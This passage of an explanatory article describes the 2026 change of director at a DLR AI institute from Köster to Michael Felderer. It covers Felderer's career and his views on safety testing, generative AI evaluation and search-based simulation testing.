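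The university and DLR made the appointment jointly under the Jülich model, in which a university appoints a professor and then grants leave for work at a research centre. TU Dortmund's *Universitätsprofessur (W2) Systems Engineering für sicherheitskritische Anwendungen*, an advertisement for a post at another DLR institute with applications due in January 2026, describes the terms in more detail. The successful candidate becomes a professor in Dortmund but heads a department at DLR in Oldenburg. They teach two hours a week during the semester, compared with the usual nine for professors in North Rhine-Westphalia, and do not have to sit on university committees.

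The joint appointment model is designed for people who spend most of their working time at a research centre, though Köster's own terms may differ. The Bochum chair therefore gave him no obvious reason to leave the institute, and the university announced that he would continue as the institute's founding director. Because DLR and the university are separate organisations, a change at DLR does not by itself show whether anything has changed in Bochum.

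### The change of director

Köster represented the institute publicly until at least December 2025. He presented its work to Kemmer when she visited in July. In December, he and Odrowski gave industry an overview of its research at the DLR Expo, where twelve DLR institutes showed their AI projects, as DLR (2025) reported. On 3 February 2026, Schab still described him as founding director.

By 30 May 2026 DLR listed Michael Felderer as acting director on the institute's website, and it still did on 4 December. The listing therefore changed within the 116 days after the Bochum announcement. The handover may have happened on a slightly different date, since organisations do not always update their websites the same day.

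Searches in December 2026 found no announcement of the change, no explanation for it and no permanent successor. They also found nothing published after February 2026 about Köster's current role at DLR or in Bochum.

It is also unclear whether Köster still coordinates Safe AI Engineering. DLR named him as coordinator in January 2026, before the change of director. The project's partners planned to present their interim results in Hannover on 16 September, but the IAA TRANSPORTATION trade fair's announcement, *Safe AI Engineering Midterm Event*, names no speakers.

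### Michael Felderer

Felderer, born in Austria in 1978, is a software engineering researcher. He was a professor at the University of Innsbruck and a visiting professor at the Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden until 2022. From 2012 to 2020 he also managed a university spin-off that advised companies on software and security engineering. In January 2023 he became director of DLR's Institute of Software Technology and a professor at the University of Cologne. DLR's *New director for the Institute of Software Technology, Professor Dr. Michael Felderer* (2023) put that institute's staff at around 140 across seven sites, more than the 120 once planned for the AI institute. DLR's *Head of Institute* presents him as its director, so he appears to run both institutes.

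Felderer's DLR profile lists AI engineering and trustworthy AI first among his research subjects. He also works on software for quantum computers and on checking the quality of software, including its safety and security. His expertise therefore overlaps with that of several departments at the AI institute, above all Hallerbach's. Unlike Köster, who came to these questions from automated driving, Felderer came to them from software testing.

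In an interview on his appointment in 2023, Felderer said that the interaction of safety and security was important for certifying products, but that automated analysis of the two together was "still in its infancy". Engineers need such analysis for software updates, for example. A manufacturer has to close a security hole in a car quickly, but the repair changes software that engineers have already shown to be safe. Repeating all the safety tests first gives attackers more time to use the hole, but an untested repair may introduce a dangerous error. A combined analysis would have to identify which parts of the safety argument the repair affects, so that engineers could repeat only the relevant tests.

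Felderer also spoke about generative AI such as ChatGPT, a subject missing from Köster's published statements. He said that checking the text and code it produces for robustness, fairness and other qualities required new methods. A conventional test compares a program's output with the correct result, which is difficult with generated text because many answers can be acceptable and the same question may produce a different one each time.

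Another of Felderer's examples is close to Köster's earlier research on critical traffic scenarios. Asked about the benefits of combining a university chair with a DLR institute, he suggested that university researchers could develop AI algorithms that generate test cases, and that DLR could apply them to its powerful simulations to find safety-critical situations efficiently.

A search algorithm can save a lot of simulation time. Suppose a test scenario has three variables, such as the speed of a car, its distance from a pedestrian and the moment the pedestrian steps into the road, with 100 possible values each. Simulating all one million combinations one after another, at ten seconds each, takes almost 116 days. A search algorithm starts with a few random combinations, keeps those in which the car comes closest to hitting the pedestrian and varies them slightly. It may find a collision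 after a few thousand runs, which take less than a day. If it finds none, the engineers cannot conclude that the car is safe, because the algorithm may have missed a dangerous combination.
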